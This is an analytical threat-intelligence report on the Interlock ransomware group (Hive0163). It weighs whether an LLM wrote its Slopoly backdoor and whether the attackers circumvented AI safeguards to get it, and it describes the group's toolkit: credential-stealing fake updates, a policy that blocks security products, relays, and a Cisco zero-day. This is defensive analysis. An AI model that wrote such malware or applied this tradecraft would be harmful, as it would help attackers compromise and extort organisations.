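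A smaller study comes closer to what IBM's analysts did. Djire (2026), in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, asked eight LLMs to judge whether people or machines had written short programs in C++, Java and Python. The test used 18 programming problems, each with one human solution and one from each of seven AI code generators. GPT-5-mini was the most accurate judge when it gave only a verdict, and was right 76% to 96% of the time, depending on the generator.

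Djire then told the judges to examine the comments, names, keywords and libraries first, much as an analyst might. GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell on the code of all seven generators, to between 43% and 77%. Claude Sonnet 5 improved on all seven, but its accuracy still ranged from 49% to 94%. Guessing would have given about 50%. Two of the three specialised detectors in the study classified almost all the code as AI-written.

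The experiment used only 18 human solutions and mostly older code generators, so the exact percentages don't mean much. But it shows that looking closely at comments and names can mislead a judge as well as help one. IBM does not report testing its signs of AI authorship on scripts of known origin, so there is no way to tell how often they would mislead its analysts.

The evidence still supports saying that an LLM "likely" wrote Slopoly, but not that it certainly did. The signs fit an LLM well, and IBM's analysts had the full script and long experience with the group's other malware. The Hacker News' *Ransomware Attacks* (2026) keeps IBM's caution by calling Slopoly "suspected" AI-generated malware, while the OECD's AI-generated summary presents its development with LLMs as a fact.

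### Safeguards, the model and development time

IBM draws three further conclusions about how the attackers used AI. All three depend on an LLM having written the script, and the script supports some of them better than others.

#### Whether the attackers circumvented safeguards

Many AI companies train their models to refuse requests for malware and monitor accounts for misuse. IBM X-Force argues that Slopoly's variable names show that the model wrote the script for a malicious purpose, so the attackers must have circumvented any safeguards the model had. The names make an innocent misunderstanding less likely, because the phrase "C2 Persistence Client", which the model wrote in a comment, refers to remote control of a computer.

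But "circumvented" implies that someone overcame a safeguard, and the script cannot show that. Security testers also use C2 frameworks, so a model may have treated the request as legitimate. A person may also have changed the names afterwards. Or the model may have had no safeguards, which IBM allows for with the words "if present". Pianese and colleagues found that openly available models small enough to run on consumer hardware can produce working malicious PowerShell, so the attackers did not necessarily need a commercial service.

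If an LLM wrote the script with its current names and comments, the safest conclusion is that no safeguard stopped it. This does not show that any particular company's protections failed.

#### Whether the model was a less advanced one

IBM could not determine which model wrote Slopoly, but thought the script's quality suggested a less advanced one. The exaggerated comment and the unused function are consistent with that, but also with a strong model whose user gave vague instructions and didn't check the result. A script's quality depends on the request, the number of revisions and any human editing, none of which is known here.

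Of IBM's three conclusions, the one that a weak model wrote Slopoly has the least support in the script. IBM calls Slopoly a "fully functional backdoor", and the user may have wanted a simple script. Comments that reveal AI authorship don't suggest a weak model either, because comments helped Xu and colleagues' detector recognise code from some of the strongest models available.

#### Whether AI shortened development

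IBM also takes Slopoly as a sign that attackers using AI can now build a malware framework in "a fraction of the time" it once took. This is plausible for a short script, since LLMs can write one in minutes. But the Slopoly code doesn't show how long it took to write. IBM has not published the timestamp it found, and even the timestamp would probably show when someone generated this copy, not when work on the program began.

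The script is only part of the framework. Someone also had to make or obtain the builder and the server software, set up the server and check that everything worked together. If the jitter function is left over from repeated revisions, as IBM suggests, the script took more than one attempt. Nobody outside the group knows whether the work took hours or weeks.

Any time AI saved in writing Slopoly did not necessarily make this attack faster. The operators already had NodeSnake and InterlockRAT running when they installed Slopoly, so they did not have to wait for a new backdoor. AI would have saved time only compared with writing another backdoor by hand, which they may never have intended to do.

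Records of conversations with the model could settle much of this, because they would show the requests, the refusals and the time between versions. Investigators sometimes find such records. SOCRadar's *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware* (2026) describes exposed servers used by affiliates of two other ransomware operations, and Ahmed (2026) reports that the affiliates exposed 8,257 AI messages. No comparable records are public for Slopoly.

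IBM's broader concern applies however long Slopoly took to write. If writing malware takes little enough effort, attackers could use a program once and produce a different one for the next victim. IBM expects such "ephemeral malware" to make attribution harder, because investigators often connect attacks through shared code. Two unrelated criminals who use the same model might also end up with similar backdoors, which could lead an analyst to connect them by mistake.

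### Expected improvements and later AI use

Ramos-Beauchamp told IT Brew that the mediocre quality of AI-written malware was "likely temporary". She expected later scripts to have better obfuscation, settings that can change during an attack, and better ways of evading security software, as models improve and attackers learn to prompt them. Slopoly lacks most of these features. For example, its fixed contact intervals are a weakness that changeable settings could remove.

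Anna Pham, an analyst at the security company Huntress, had seen AI-assisted backdoors in the form of scripts, but she told IT Brew in March 2026 that AI could not yet write complex malware in languages such as Go and Rust without a lot of work by the attacker. Coding models have improved considerably since then.

As of early December 2026, no other AI-written tool appears to have been publicly tied to Hive0163. For its June study, IBM X-Force examined more than a dozen malware variants, along with tools from staging servers it believes the group operates, and did not identify any of them as AI-written. The study mentions AI only in its conclusion, where IBM says AI-generated malware has greatly reduced the cost of development.

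This is weak evidence that the group stopped using AI. Much of its malware is compiled from the programmer's text into machine instructions. Compilation removes the comments and usually the variable names, and IBM X-Force warned in March that LLM authorship is much harder to recognise in compiled programs than in scripts. Analysts are therefore most likely to notice AI-written malware when it is a readable script like Slopoly, and could miss an LLM's part in the group's other tools.

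## What the attackers' own servers revealed

Slopoly is only one script from one victim, but the group's staging servers show more of what it had available at about the same time. Amazon's threat-intelligence team looked inside one in March 2026, and IBM X-Force analysed tools from two servers that it considers likely to belong to Hive0163. Finding a tool on such a server shows that the attackers had it ready, but not that they used it on anyone.

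### How Amazon and IBM got the tools

Amazon runs MadPot, a worldwide network of decoy servers (honeypots) that attract attackers so that analysts can record what they do. On 4 March 2026, Cisco disclosed a serious flaw in its firewall-management software. Amazon's analysts then searched for past and current attempts to exploit it and found activity going back to 26 January.

The attackers designed their attacks so that a compromised target would upload a particular file to an address they had chosen. Amazon's analysts uploaded the file themselves, posing as a newly compromised machine, and received commands to download and run a Linux program from another server. When they fetched the program, they found that the server also distributed a large collection of the group's tools and that the attackers had secured it poorly.

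The server had a separate area for each target, which the attackers used to send tools to the target's machines and collect files from them. AWS does not say who the targets were, how many there were, or whether the collected files included stolen documents.

AWS attributes the material to Interlock mainly because of an embedded ransom note and the address of a negotiation site, which is the same Tor address that Health-ISAC lists for Interlock's leak site. This is a strong link because Tor derives a site's address from a cryptographic key, and only someone with the key can run a site there. An impostor could copy the address into a ransom note, but the victim would then negotiate with Interlock.

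IBM X-Force says it analysed programs "discovered on staging servers" and dates one of the finds to early 2026, but it does not explain how it located the servers or gained access to them. The servers held versions of NodeSnake, InterlockRAT and Supper, along with three ransomware files wrapped in the JunkFiction crypter, which supports IBM's attribution to Hive0163.

### The Cisco flaw

Cisco Secure Firewall Management Center lets administrators control a company's Cisco firewalls from one place. The flaw, CVE-2026-20131, was in its web-based management page and received the maximum severity score of 10. According to Cisco (2026), an attacker could use the flaw remotely, without a password, to run code with full control of the device.

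Interlock exploited the flaw as a zero-day, meaning before the software's maker had released a fix. Until 4 March, even a customer who installed every update promptly would have been vulnerable.

Attackers can also exploit such a flaw without deceiving anyone. In July 2025, CISA had described Interlock getting in through fake browser updates on compromised websites, which depends on an employee making a mistake. Staff training does not protect against an attack on a management page.

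The management system is also a valuable starting point for an intruder because it communicates with firewalls across the network and holds their settings. An intruder could use it to learn how the network is laid out and might be able to weaken the firewall rules. Cisco says the flaw did not affect the software that runs on the firewalls, but an intruder who controls the management system may not need a flaw there. AWS does not report that Interlock changed any firewall settings.

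Companies often cannot install ordinary security software on such devices, which makes an intruder harder to spot. The group also had a backdoor that existed only in the web server's memory, so a disk scan would not have detected it.

The update was the only fix Cisco offered, though it said that keeping the management page off the public internet reduces the risk. That precaution would also have helped in January, when customers had no way of knowing about the flaw.

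#### How long the group had a head start

AWS says the exploitation began on 26 January, 36 days before disclosure on 4 March. The dates are 37 days apart, or 36 if only the full days in between are counted. The same article says the group had "a week's head start", which The Record's *Interlock ransomware gang exploited Cisco firewall zero-day weeks before disclosure* quotes without comment, but Amazon's own dates give a head start of more than five weeks.

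The January date is slightly less certain than the headlines suggest. AWS states it as fact in one place but elsewhere calls the January activity "potentially related" to the flaw. Its list of technical traces gives different server addresses for January and March. However, requests in both months listed the same browser and version and set up encrypted connections in the same distinctive way. Unrelated attackers using the same software could share those traits, but few people outside Cisco should have known about the flaw in January, so a single group is the simplest explanation.

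A Cisco employee found the flaw during internal testing, and the company added a note about exploitation only on 18 March, two weeks after it released the fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders US Government to Patch Maximum Severity Cisco Flaw* incorrectly says that the fix came after reports of exploitation by Interlock, and its figure of "several months" for how long Interlock had been exploiting the flaw is also wrong.

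Cisco's note refers to "attempted exploitation", which the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) summarised as active exploitation, a stronger claim. Neither Cisco nor Amazon names an organisation that Interlock broke into this way or says how many intrusions succeeded.

On 19 March, CISA gave US federal civilian agencies three days to install the fix, or to stop using the product if they couldn't. Infosecurity Magazine calls this deadline unusually short. The fix closes the flaw but does not remove intruders who are already inside, so AWS also advises customers to search their logs and check for unauthorised copies of ScreenConnect.

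AWS does not say how Interlock learned of the flaw. The group may have found it or bought it from someone who did, so its access to this valuable secret does not necessarily show that its members can discover such flaws themselves.

### The tools by purpose

AWS says the server exposed the group's complete toolkit, but IBM X-Force lists several kinds of tool that AWS does not mention. Either AWS left some out or the group kept some elsewhere. The table shows the main finds.

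| Purpose | AWS | IBM X-Force |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | JavaScript and Java backdoors, a memory-only backdoor, ScreenConnect | NodeSnake, InterlockRAT, Supper, Sliver, ScreenConnect |
| Stealing passwords and other credentials | Volatility, Certify | Volatility, Certify, NTLMThief, a tool for decrypting Chrome data, a fake Windows update |
| Mapping the network | A PowerShell survey script | Advanced Port Scanner, MSSQLHound |
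| Hiding traffic | A script that turns servers into relays | SystemBC |
| Disabling defences | None described | A Windows policy that blocks security products |

Much of this is free or commercial software. Sliver, for example, is an open-source framework that security testers use to control machines during authorised exercises. Attackers get a well-tested program without having to write one.

The group had several ways to obtain credentials because one stolen login rarely gives access to everything. Some of the tools IBM found search the places where Windows or Chrome stores passwords, while others collect data that an attacker can use to try to guess them. IBM also found WinPMem, which copies a computer's memory, and Volatility, which examines such copies. Investigators normally use Volatility to study attacks, but the memory it examines may contain passwords or login tokens.

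Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attackers used Volatility to access stored credentials, but AWS reports only that the tool was present and found no sign of automated use.

Certify looks for mistakes in the system that issues digital certificates on a company's Windows network. Some mistakes let an ordinary user obtain a certificate that works as someone else's login. This can be worse than a stolen password, because the certificate may still let an intruder in after the victim resets every password.

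IBM also found programs that exploit two Windows flaws, PrintNightmare from 2021 and another from 2023, to gain greater control of a computer. Microsoft fixed both long ago. The group was evidently prepared to use well-known flaws to take over machines, as well as an unknown one to get into a network.

Amazon recovered a script that surveys Windows computers, recording their hardware, installed software, virtual machines, network connections, remote-desktop logins, browsing history, stored passwords and the names of users' files. It saves each computer's results in a separate folder on a shared drive, compresses them and deletes the uncompressed copies. The attackers could then compare machines across the company and decide which held valuable data and which to encrypt. The script contained the address of one shared drive, so someone had probably prepared it for a specific victim.

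Another script hides the attackers' traffic by turning a rented or hijacked Linux server into a relay that passes web traffic to a server behind it. A victim who traces the connection finds only the relay. The relay erases its logs every five minutes, so an investigator who seizes it will find very little history. SystemBC works similarly inside a victim's network, sending the attackers' traffic through an infected machine.

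The script contains the address of the server behind the relay, so anyone who recovers it can trace an attack one step past the relay. AWS describes tracing attacks through these relays as nearly impossible, which is true for someone who has only the traffic. The attackers included protection against people guessing the relay's password, but took less care with the staging server where they kept the script.

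#### A Windows update that asks for a password

One tool on the attackers' servers shows the user a fake Windows update. When the progress counter reaches 4%, a prompt for the user's password appears. The tool saves whatever the user types and can send it to the attackers. The prompt is adapted from CredPhish, a tool published by the security-testing company Black Hills Information Security.

The attackers must already control the computer to show the fake update. They still want the password because controlling a computer does not necessarily reveal it, and it may also open the user's email or other machines on the network. An update is a sensible disguise because people expect one to take over the screen and wait for it to finish. But genuine Windows updates do not normally stop partway through to ask for a password, and an employee who knows this can report the window instead of filling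 it in.

The copy on the server already contained an employee's username and company domain to make the window look familiar. IBM X-Force found the employee on the company's public website but did not find the company on Interlock's leak site. The company may have paid or stopped the attack in time, or the attackers may never have carried it out. In any of these cases, a count of the names on the leak site would not include the company.

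#### A Windows policy that blocks security products

Windows Defender Application Control lets a company decide which programs its computers may run, and administrators normally use it to keep malware out. IBM found a custom policy that instead blocks Microsoft Defender, parts of Sophos's security software and SmartScreen, the Windows feature that warns about suspicious downloads and websites. The policy permits PowerShell, Dropbox, Google Drive's installer, the programs that run the group's JavaScript and Java backdoors, and an Interlock encryptor that IBM found on the same server.

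Attackers more often try to shut down security software that is already running. Health-ISAC lists Process Hacker, a legitimate administration tool, as one that ransomware groups use for this. Many security products resist being shut down, but they rely on Windows to start them, and this policy prevents Windows from doing so.

An attacker needs administrator rights to install the policy, so it can't help with the first break-in. Sophos is the only outside security company IBM mentions when describing the blocked products, so the group may have written the policy for a victim that used Sophos. A company with a different product might have kept its protection. IBM does not say whether the attackers ever installed the policy on a victim's computers. If they did, defenders could have noticed a policy that nobody in the company had created, or computers whose security software had suddenly stopped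 reporting.

### Whether the two finds corroborate each other

Amazon's and IBM's accounts both mention ScreenConnect, Volatility and Certify. ScreenConnect and Volatility are weak evidence that the two companies were looking at the same group, because many others use them. AWS notes that both ransomware groups and state-backed hackers have used Volatility.

The Certify match is more specific because the two files are identical. Amazon and IBM list the same hash for the tool. A hash is a short value calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Certify's source code is public, and people who compile it separately usually get slightly different files, so the match suggests that both finds contained copies of one compiled program. But ready-made copies circulate online, and two unrelated criminals could easily download the same one.

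AWS published only two file hashes from its investigation, because the attackers had altered most of their files for each target. An identical copy of a public tool could turn up in both finds by chance much more easily than one of those altered files.

One of the files IBM found on the staging servers is also on Health-ISAC's list of files linked to Interlock. IBM X-Force identifies it as Advanced Port Scanner, a legitimate program that finds open services on a network, while Health-ISAC describes it as malware posing as Internet Explorer. Both organisations give the same hash, so they are describing the same file, but the hash can't be used to determine which description is right. The second listing may not be a separate sighting, since organisations often copy entries from each other's lists.

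Amazon and IBM may also have examined some of the same material. One of IBM's two servers has a different internet address from the staging server on Amazon's list, so the companies do not appear to have looked at exactly the same set of machines. But IBM's other server could still be one that Amazon examined, and attackers can copy a server's contents to a new address. IBM mentions Amazon's report but does not say how the two sets of servers relate or which of its own servers held Certify. If the file came from a machine that Amazon had also examined, the match would be a single observation counted twice.

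Stronger evidence links each find to Interlock separately. Amazon had the ransom note and the Tor address, while IBM had the wrapped ransomware and backdoors that few other criminals use. The JavaScript and Java backdoors that Amazon describes also work much like InterlockRAT, with the same kind of always-open connection, command line and tunnel. Together, these details would support IBM's match between Hive0163 and Interlock even if neither server had held a copy of Certify.

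### The time-zone estimate

AWS estimates with 75–80% confidence that the operators work in the UTC+3 time zone. Its analysts collected timestamps from the attackers' activity, files on the staging server and data embedded in the tools, then tested every time zone to see which gave the most plausible working day. In UTC+3, activity peaked between 12:00 and 18:00, with a quiet period from 00:30 to about 08:30, when the operators were probably asleep.

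The next table converts those hours to other time zones.

| Time zone | First activity | Peak | Quiet period |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTC−5 (New York in winter) | 00:30 | 04:00–10:00 | 16:30–00:30 |
| UTC+2 (Kyiv in winter) | 07:30 | 11:00–17:00 | 23:30–07:30 |
| UTC+3 (Moscow) | 08:30 | 12:00–18:00 | 00:30–08:30 |
| UTC+4 (Dubai) | 09:30 | 13:00–19:00 | 01:30–09:30 |

The New York hours would suit only someone who works through the night, but the hours for Kyiv and Dubai look almost as ordinary as those for Moscow. The method is therefore better at ruling out distant time zones than at choosing between neighbouring ones. That choice depends on when the analysts expect a criminal to start the day. AWS does not say how many timestamps it used or how it arrived at its confidence figure.

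The operators could also be working from another time zone and choosing hours when American defenders are asleep. The peak falls between 04:00 and 10:00 in New York, and much of it comes before American offices open. Attackers can also falsify timestamps, and in a group with several teams, the people who run the servers may live far from those who write the malware or negotiate with victims.

Even if UTC+3 is correct, it does not identify a country, because western Russia, Belarus, Turkey, Saudi Arabia, Iraq, Kenya and Ethiopia all use it. AWS names no country, and The Record mentions Moscow and several Middle Eastern countries. But SecurityWeek's *Cisco Firewall Vulnerability Exploited as Zero-Day in Interlock Ransomware Attacks* says that Amazon "found links to Russia" and that the hackers are likely based there.

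Russia is a reasonable guess because many ransomware groups are Russian-speaking, but that reason comes from other groups, not from Interlock's servers. The country is also less certain than the time zone, unless all ransomware operators in that zone are in Russia. If there is an 80% chance that the operators work in UTC+3, and a 75% chance (a figure invented for this example) that ransomware operators in that zone are in Russia, the chance that they are in the Russian part of the zone is 60%.

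### The toolkit and Slopoly

The Slopoly attack, the exploitation of the Cisco flaw and one of IBM's server finds all date from early 2026. The group was therefore using a secret way into firewall-management systems at about the same time as Slopoly, a PowerShell script with fixed timers and an unused function. Golo Mühr of IBM called AI-generated malware such as Slopoly "relatively unspectacular", according to The Hacker News' *Hive0163 Uses AI-Assisted Slopoly Malware for Persistent Access in Ransomware Attacks* (2026).

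The JavaScript backdoor that Amazon recovered can transfer files in both directions. If it loses contact with its server, it tries others in random order and waits longer after each failure, which makes its traffic less regular. IBM describes none of these abilities in Slopoly.

Hive0163 did not need AI to be dangerous. The tools on these servers let it keep control of a network, steal passwords, find valuable machines, get past security products and encrypt files, and nothing in either account suggests that any of this depended on Slopoly. AI may still have helped with some of the tools. AWS does not discuss who wrote the survey and relay scripts, and an LLM could easily write short scripts like these. But the group had been running ransomware attacks since 2024, and much of what it kept on the servers was software anyone can download or buy.

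Less established criminals would have more to gain from AI than Hive0163. IBM X-Force argues that cheap AI-generated malware lets less skilled attackers rely less on specialist suppliers. Even a script as plain as Slopoly would be a new capability for an attacker with no private backdoor, whereas Hive0163 already had several better backdoors.

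## What shared code says about the group's partners

Some of the backdoors on the group's staging servers have also been used in other criminals' attacks, and parts of the backdoors' code appear in malware with different names. In its June 2026 study, IBM X-Force used these overlaps to work out who supplies Hive0163 and which other groups it may be connected to.

### How IBM compared the malware

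The study draws on more than two years of observations. IBM looked for code, crypters, signing certificates and C2 servers shared by two or more programs. It combined the results with other companies' reports to map which malware delivers which.

Most of the map comes from observations of single steps. Analysts might see a fake installer fetch a downloader in one incident and the same downloader fetch a backdoor in another. The map joins these steps, so it can show a chain of infection that nobody has observed from start to finish.

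To infer partnerships from the map, IBM has to assume that criminals do not sell these tools widely. Finding a backdoor in two groups' attacks is a good reason to suspect a connection if the backdoor has three users, but means very little if it has 300. IBM X-Force has medium to high confidence that the malware families have comparatively few users, because it has tracked samples for a long time. But analysts can count only the users whose attacks they see, so a tool may have more users than its known samples suggest. IBM also expects exclusivity to vary, since some groups keep their malware to themselves while others sell access or share the source code.

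Private crypters are useful evidence of partnerships because their developers have to keep changing them as security products begin to detect their output. If a group's malware keeps appearing in new versions of the same private crypter, the group probably has a continuing relationship with the developer.

Shared code-signing certificates are weaker evidence, because two programs with the same certificate may come from one group or from two customers of one seller. A certificate identifies a program's publisher, which makes Windows and security products less likely to flag the program. Criminals buy fraudulent certificates on underground forums. In May 2026 Microsoft disrupted Fox Tempest, a service that signed malware for paying criminals, including some behind Rhysida attacks. IBM could not tell whether Interlock's certificates came from that service or another.

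### JunkFiction

JunkFiction is Hive0163's preferred crypter. When a JunkFiction file runs, it decrypts the program hidden inside it and writes that program over itself in memory. This would normally destroy the loader before it finished, so JunkFiction places its essential code after useless functions that take up more space than the hidden program. The hidden program then overwrites only this junk. The junk also slows analysts down, because the loader's real instructions are scattered through it in small pieces.

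IBM X-Force found eight kinds of malware inside the JunkFiction loader, including the Interlock encryptor, Supper, a keylogger and a credential stealer. In one passage, it calls JunkFiction exclusive to Hive0163. If analysts rely on that, they may attribute every new JunkFiction sample to Hive0163 and miss a second customer.

A related program, the JunkFiction downloader, poses as an installer. It sends a description of the computer to its server and runs whatever comes back. IBM thinks the crypter and the downloader probably have the same developer. It also found several connections between the downloader and NodeSnake. Some versions of the two contacted the same server, at the same path, during the same period. The shared server is especially good evidence because, although code can be shared, somebody has to run the server that answers both programs. In late 2024 the attackers packed the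 JunkFiction downloader inside a Python program, and a few months later they used the same kind of package to deliver NodeSnake.

Evidence other than shared code also links the downloader to Hive0163. In December 2025, someone was distributing the downloader through fake Microsoft Teams installers. During an Interlock intrusion, IBM saw the attackers themselves install it from the same download site. IBM attributes that campaign to Hive0163 with high confidence.

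### Supper's shared parts

Like InterlockRAT, Supper is a backdoor that gives an attacker an interactive command line and a tunnel into the victim's network. Later versions can receive new server addresses and save them to disk, so the attackers can keep control after losing a server. IBM considers the two backdoors separate programs, partly because they encrypt their traffic differently, but thinks they share a code base or developers.

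Their command lists are a good reason to think so. Each backdoor identifies the commands it receives by number. Supper has its own numbering, but it also stores a second number for each command, which it rarely uses. IBM X-Force noticed that some of these second numbers match InterlockRAT's. The table compares seven shared functions, with the numbers converted to decimal.

| Function | InterlockRAT's number | Supper's second number |
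|---|---|---|
| Open a tunnel | 5 | 5 |
| Close a tunnel | 7 | 7 |
| Shut down | 11 | 11 |
| Delete itself | 12 | 12 |
| Change the waiting time | 6 | 15 |
| Start an interactive command line | 160 | 10 |
| Run one command | 161 | 16 |

The matching numbers are more likely to be left over from older code than to be a coincidence, because closing a tunnel doesn't require the number 7 and Supper hardly uses these numbers anyway. Shared functions are weaker evidence of a link, since attackers everywhere need them. Both backdoors also shut down if the server's first reply contains a 2, and shut down and delete themselves if it contains a 1.

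The numbers do not show which program came first. Analysts found Supper in July 2024, before they saw InterlockRAT, but both could descend from a program that nobody has found. IBM also compiled Supper's list from several versions and does not say when the second numbers first appeared.

Supper also shares code with the ransomware. Older versions of the backdoor remove themselves using a tiny library that only deletes a file. The Interlock encryptor carries the same library and, according to IBM X-Force's March report, so does the JunkFiction downloader. Cisco Talos described a library that works the same way in an Interlock build compiled on 2 October 2024, so the component probably dates from the group's first weeks of ransomware attacks.

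Any programmer could write such a library in a few minutes, so the similar function is weak evidence of a connection, but the use of the same file in three programs is more significant. Most likely, the same people worked on all three or their developers had access to the same source code. Someone with a copy of Supper could also have extracted the library, though that would hardly have been worth the effort.

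### Interlock and Rhysida

Supper also appears in attacks with Rhysida ransomware. IBM compared Hive0163's preferred tools with those of a group Microsoft calls Vanilla Tempest, which deploys Rhysida.

| Purpose | Interlock (Hive0163) | Vanilla Tempest |
|---|---|---|
| Downloader | NodeSnake, JunkFiction downloader | Endico |
| Crypter | JunkFiction | Tomb |
| Backdoor | InterlockRAT, Supper | Broomstick, Supper |
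| Ransomware | Interlock | Rhysida, INC and possibly others |

Supper is the only tool in both columns, and the two groups usually wrap it in different crypters. They look like separate operations that each prepare their own copies of a common backdoor. A single team behind both would be maintaining two sets of tools for nearly every stage of an attack.

Outside attackers can rent Rhysida, so the table does not describe everyone who uses it. ThreatRoundup's *A Rhysida Affiliate Left Its Whole Playbook on an Open Server* describes an affiliate who controlled victims' machines through a homemade PowerShell backdoor called Athena and several publicly available frameworks. That toolkit has little in common with Vanilla Tempest's. A similarity between Interlock and one Rhysida attacker may therefore have nothing to do with the people who write the Rhysida encryptor.

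#### The case for a splinter group

Talos suggested in November 2024 that Interlock had probably emerged from Rhysida's operators or developers. It had low confidence in this view, and most of its evidence has other possible explanations:

- **Files the encryptors skip.** The two encryptors have similar lists of files and folders to leave alone. But all ransomware developers who want the victim's computer to keep working have to spare many of the same Windows files.
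- **A file name.** Cisco Talos found the Interlock encryptor under the name "conhost.exe", which had also appeared in Rhysida attacks. A real Windows component has that name, so it is an obvious disguise.
- **Ordinary tools.** Both groups used PowerShell scripts, AnyDesk, PuTTY and AzCopy. Talos called data theft with AzCopy an uncommon technique, but by March 2026 IBM X-Force was listing it among tools commonly seen in ransomware incidents.
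- **Ransom notes.** Both notes present the criminals as helpful partners who are alerting the victim to a breach. The tone is unusual, but anyone who had read a Rhysida note could imitate it.

These similarities are stronger evidence together than individually, but low confidence still seems right. Later reports added less evidence than their number suggests. In July 2025, CISA said only that it knew of public reporting on the similarities. The threat-intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) listed much the same similarities as Talos and added that both groups used the same supplier of access.

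Julian-Ferdinand Vögele of Recorded Future later identified the fake Chrome update from the Talos case as CleanUpLoader, another name for Vanilla Tempest's Broomstick backdoor (*Unmasking TAG-124*, 2025). That would connect Interlock to Rhysida more firmly, but IBM identifies the malware in that campaign as the JunkFiction downloader, Hive0163's own tool. If IBM is right, the case provides no evidence that Interlock used a Rhysida backdoor. IBM's identification has better public support because its description of JunkFiction matches what Talos saw. Both IBM and Talos describe malware that downloads a genuine browser installer from the same website, adds a shortcut that restarts the malware at login, and sends the computer's details to a server.

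#### Other explanations

The shared code could come from a split, a sale, or developers who worked for both groups. In each case, Supper would appear in both groups' attacks.

A split would explain why Supper and JunkFiction were in use together by July 2024, two months before the first known Interlock attacks. The people who left would have taken Supper with them. If there was a split, evidently only some of Rhysida's users left, because Rhysida claimed about 80 victims on its leak site in 2025, roughly as many as Interlock did.

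Shared developers would explain why the resemblance is so close. A developer who already had Supper's source code could easily build a related backdoor with the same internal numbers, while a customer who received only a finished copy would find that hard. The two groups' operators would not need to have met.

A sale of the finished program would explain why both groups use Supper with different crypters, but not why Supper resembles InterlockRAT. That resemblance would require that Hive0163 bought the source code or that the seller supplied both backdoors.

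Common developers or shared source code therefore explain the evidence at least as well as a split does. Comparing updates to Interlock's and Rhysida's copies of Supper could help decide between these explanations. If both copies kept gaining the same new functions at about the same time, one developer would probably still be supplying both groups. An early sale or a split would be more likely if the copies had increasingly diverged since 2024. IBM has not published such a comparison. IBM X-Force concludes that there is "a relationship or lineage" between the Interlock and Rhysida actors, but its exact nature is unknown.

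### Suppliers of access

Interlock and Rhysida have both found victims through a traffic distribution system that Recorded Future calls TAG-124 and other companies call KongTuke or LandUpdate808. Its operators hack WordPress websites and add a hidden script that sorts visitors by details such as location and browser. Most visitors notice nothing, but selected ones see a fake browser update or a ClickFix page.

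Hive0163 benefits because people already trust the hacked sites, which have included those of the Polish Centre for Testing and Certification and the Economic Community of West African States.

Sharing TAG-124 as a supplier is weak evidence of how close Interlock and Rhysida are. Vögele lists at least four other users, one of which also carries out espionage. Another is SocGholish, a fake-update operation that IBM also names as a reported supplier of access to Hive0163. SocGholish probably provided access to an Interlock victim in January 2025. Because SocGholish has used TAG-124, an attack that seems to involve only one of these suppliers may involve both.

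Analysts can also mistake a supplier for its customer. According to Health-ISAC, researchers first tracked Interlock's early intrusions as Chaya_002, then realised that Chaya_002 was the traffic distribution system Interlock used.

#### A shared victim and a shared server

Vögele found two signs that TAG-124 may be more than a supplier to Interlock. One concerns an American defence manufacturer. Between 24 February and 1 March 2025, a computer at one of the company's internet addresses was contacting an Interlock backdoor's server. TAG-124 had hacked the company's website by 5 March, and the company appeared on Interlock's leak site later that month.

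Vögele thinks some form of cooperation is more likely than coincidence. But the backdoor was active at least nine days before the first known sign of the website hack, so the dates do not show that TAG-124 gave Interlock access. TAG-124 may have hacked the website earlier without anyone noticing, or Interlock may have passed access to TAG-124. Control of a public website also does not normally give an intruder access to a company's internal network. And TAG-124 hacks so many sites that it could have hacked this one independently.

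The other sign is a server that delivered malware for TAG-124 in early 2025. It was still communicating with TAG-124's internal systems on 23 March, and soon afterwards it began communicating with a server that Interlock uses to manage its operations. The first server could have been a rental that passed from one customer to another. Vögele considers that somewhat unlikely in such a short time, but calls a closer partnership speculative.

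Vögele also studied when the operators connected to Interlock's control panel. Their activity fit a working day in UTC+3 or UTC+4, with a dip around lunchtime, which is consistent with Amazon's later estimate of UTC+3.

#### ModeloRAT

ModeloRAT is a Python backdoor that the security company Huntress first described in January 2026. KongTuke installed it only on computers joined to an organisation's managed Windows network, presumably because those are worth more to a ransomware group than home computers.

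Its commands overlap heavily with NodeSnake's, and both programs encrypt their traffic with the same method. After decrypting a message, each checks for the same four-byte sequence. IBM X-Force reasonably considers this match the most striking, because there are more than four billion possible four-byte sequences.

The match suggests that someone based part of one program on the other, but it doesn't show who. NodeSnake's developers may have written ModeloRAT for KongTuke. KongTuke may also have adapted NodeSnake itself, since it had been distributing the program and had copies. NodeSnake is a script, and a programmer who unscrambled it could rewrite it in Python. An LLM would make that translation much easier. The four-byte sequence would probably remain in the Python version, especially if both programs had to work with the same server software.

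Some of the surrounding tools also look alike. Rapid7's *When IT Support Calls* (2026) describes an April 2026 intrusion that began with a Teams message from a fake "IT Support" account and led to ModeloRAT. The attackers exploited the same 2023 Windows flaw as a program on one of Hive0163's staging servers. IBM found the two exploits highly similar. The attackers also used a fake lock screen to steal passwords, which somewhat resembles the fake Windows update on that server.

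Both finds may come from one group, or from a supplier and a customer who exchange tools. ReliaQuest, a security company that investigated similar Teams attacks, attributes them to KongTuke because the attackers reused KongTuke's custom Python loader. It describes KongTuke as an initial access broker. IBM says only that the ModeloRAT and Interlock activities may be linked.

### Former TrickBot and Conti developers

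In March 2026, IBM X-Force said it suspected ties between Hive0163 and crypter developers who once belonged to ITG23, the syndicate behind TrickBot and Conti. The best public evidence concerns Dave, an ITG23 crypter in use since at least 2020. Its developers wrapped several well-known malware families in it, including TrickBot and Conti, and have kept updating it. Dave samples are less common now, but IBM has found Supper inside some of the recent ones.

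In late 2025, two copies of Supper were signed with the same certificate. One was wrapped in Dave and the other in Tomb, Vanilla Tempest's preferred crypter. CERT Polska, a Polish incident-response team, also reported an incident in which Dave hid both Supper and IceNova, a backdoor that IBM attributes to the group behind the older IcedID malware.

Most of this evidence points towards Rhysida. In June, IBM X-Force interpreted it by proposing a relationship between former TrickBot and Conti members, IceNova and the Rhysida actors, but did not include Interlock. Interlock's connection is mainly through Supper, which several groups use. IBM may have unpublished grounds for its March suspicion, but the public evidence does not show that former Conti developers work for Hive0163.

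### NodeSnake's vendor ID

NodeSnake's "vendor ID" may identify affiliates, as IBM suggests, but a closed group could use one too. If the group gets access from several suppliers, it needs to know which one delivered each infected computer, if only to pay the right one. Newer versions of the JunkFiction downloader send a five-digit "mission ID", which could serve a similar purpose, such as distinguishing campaigns.

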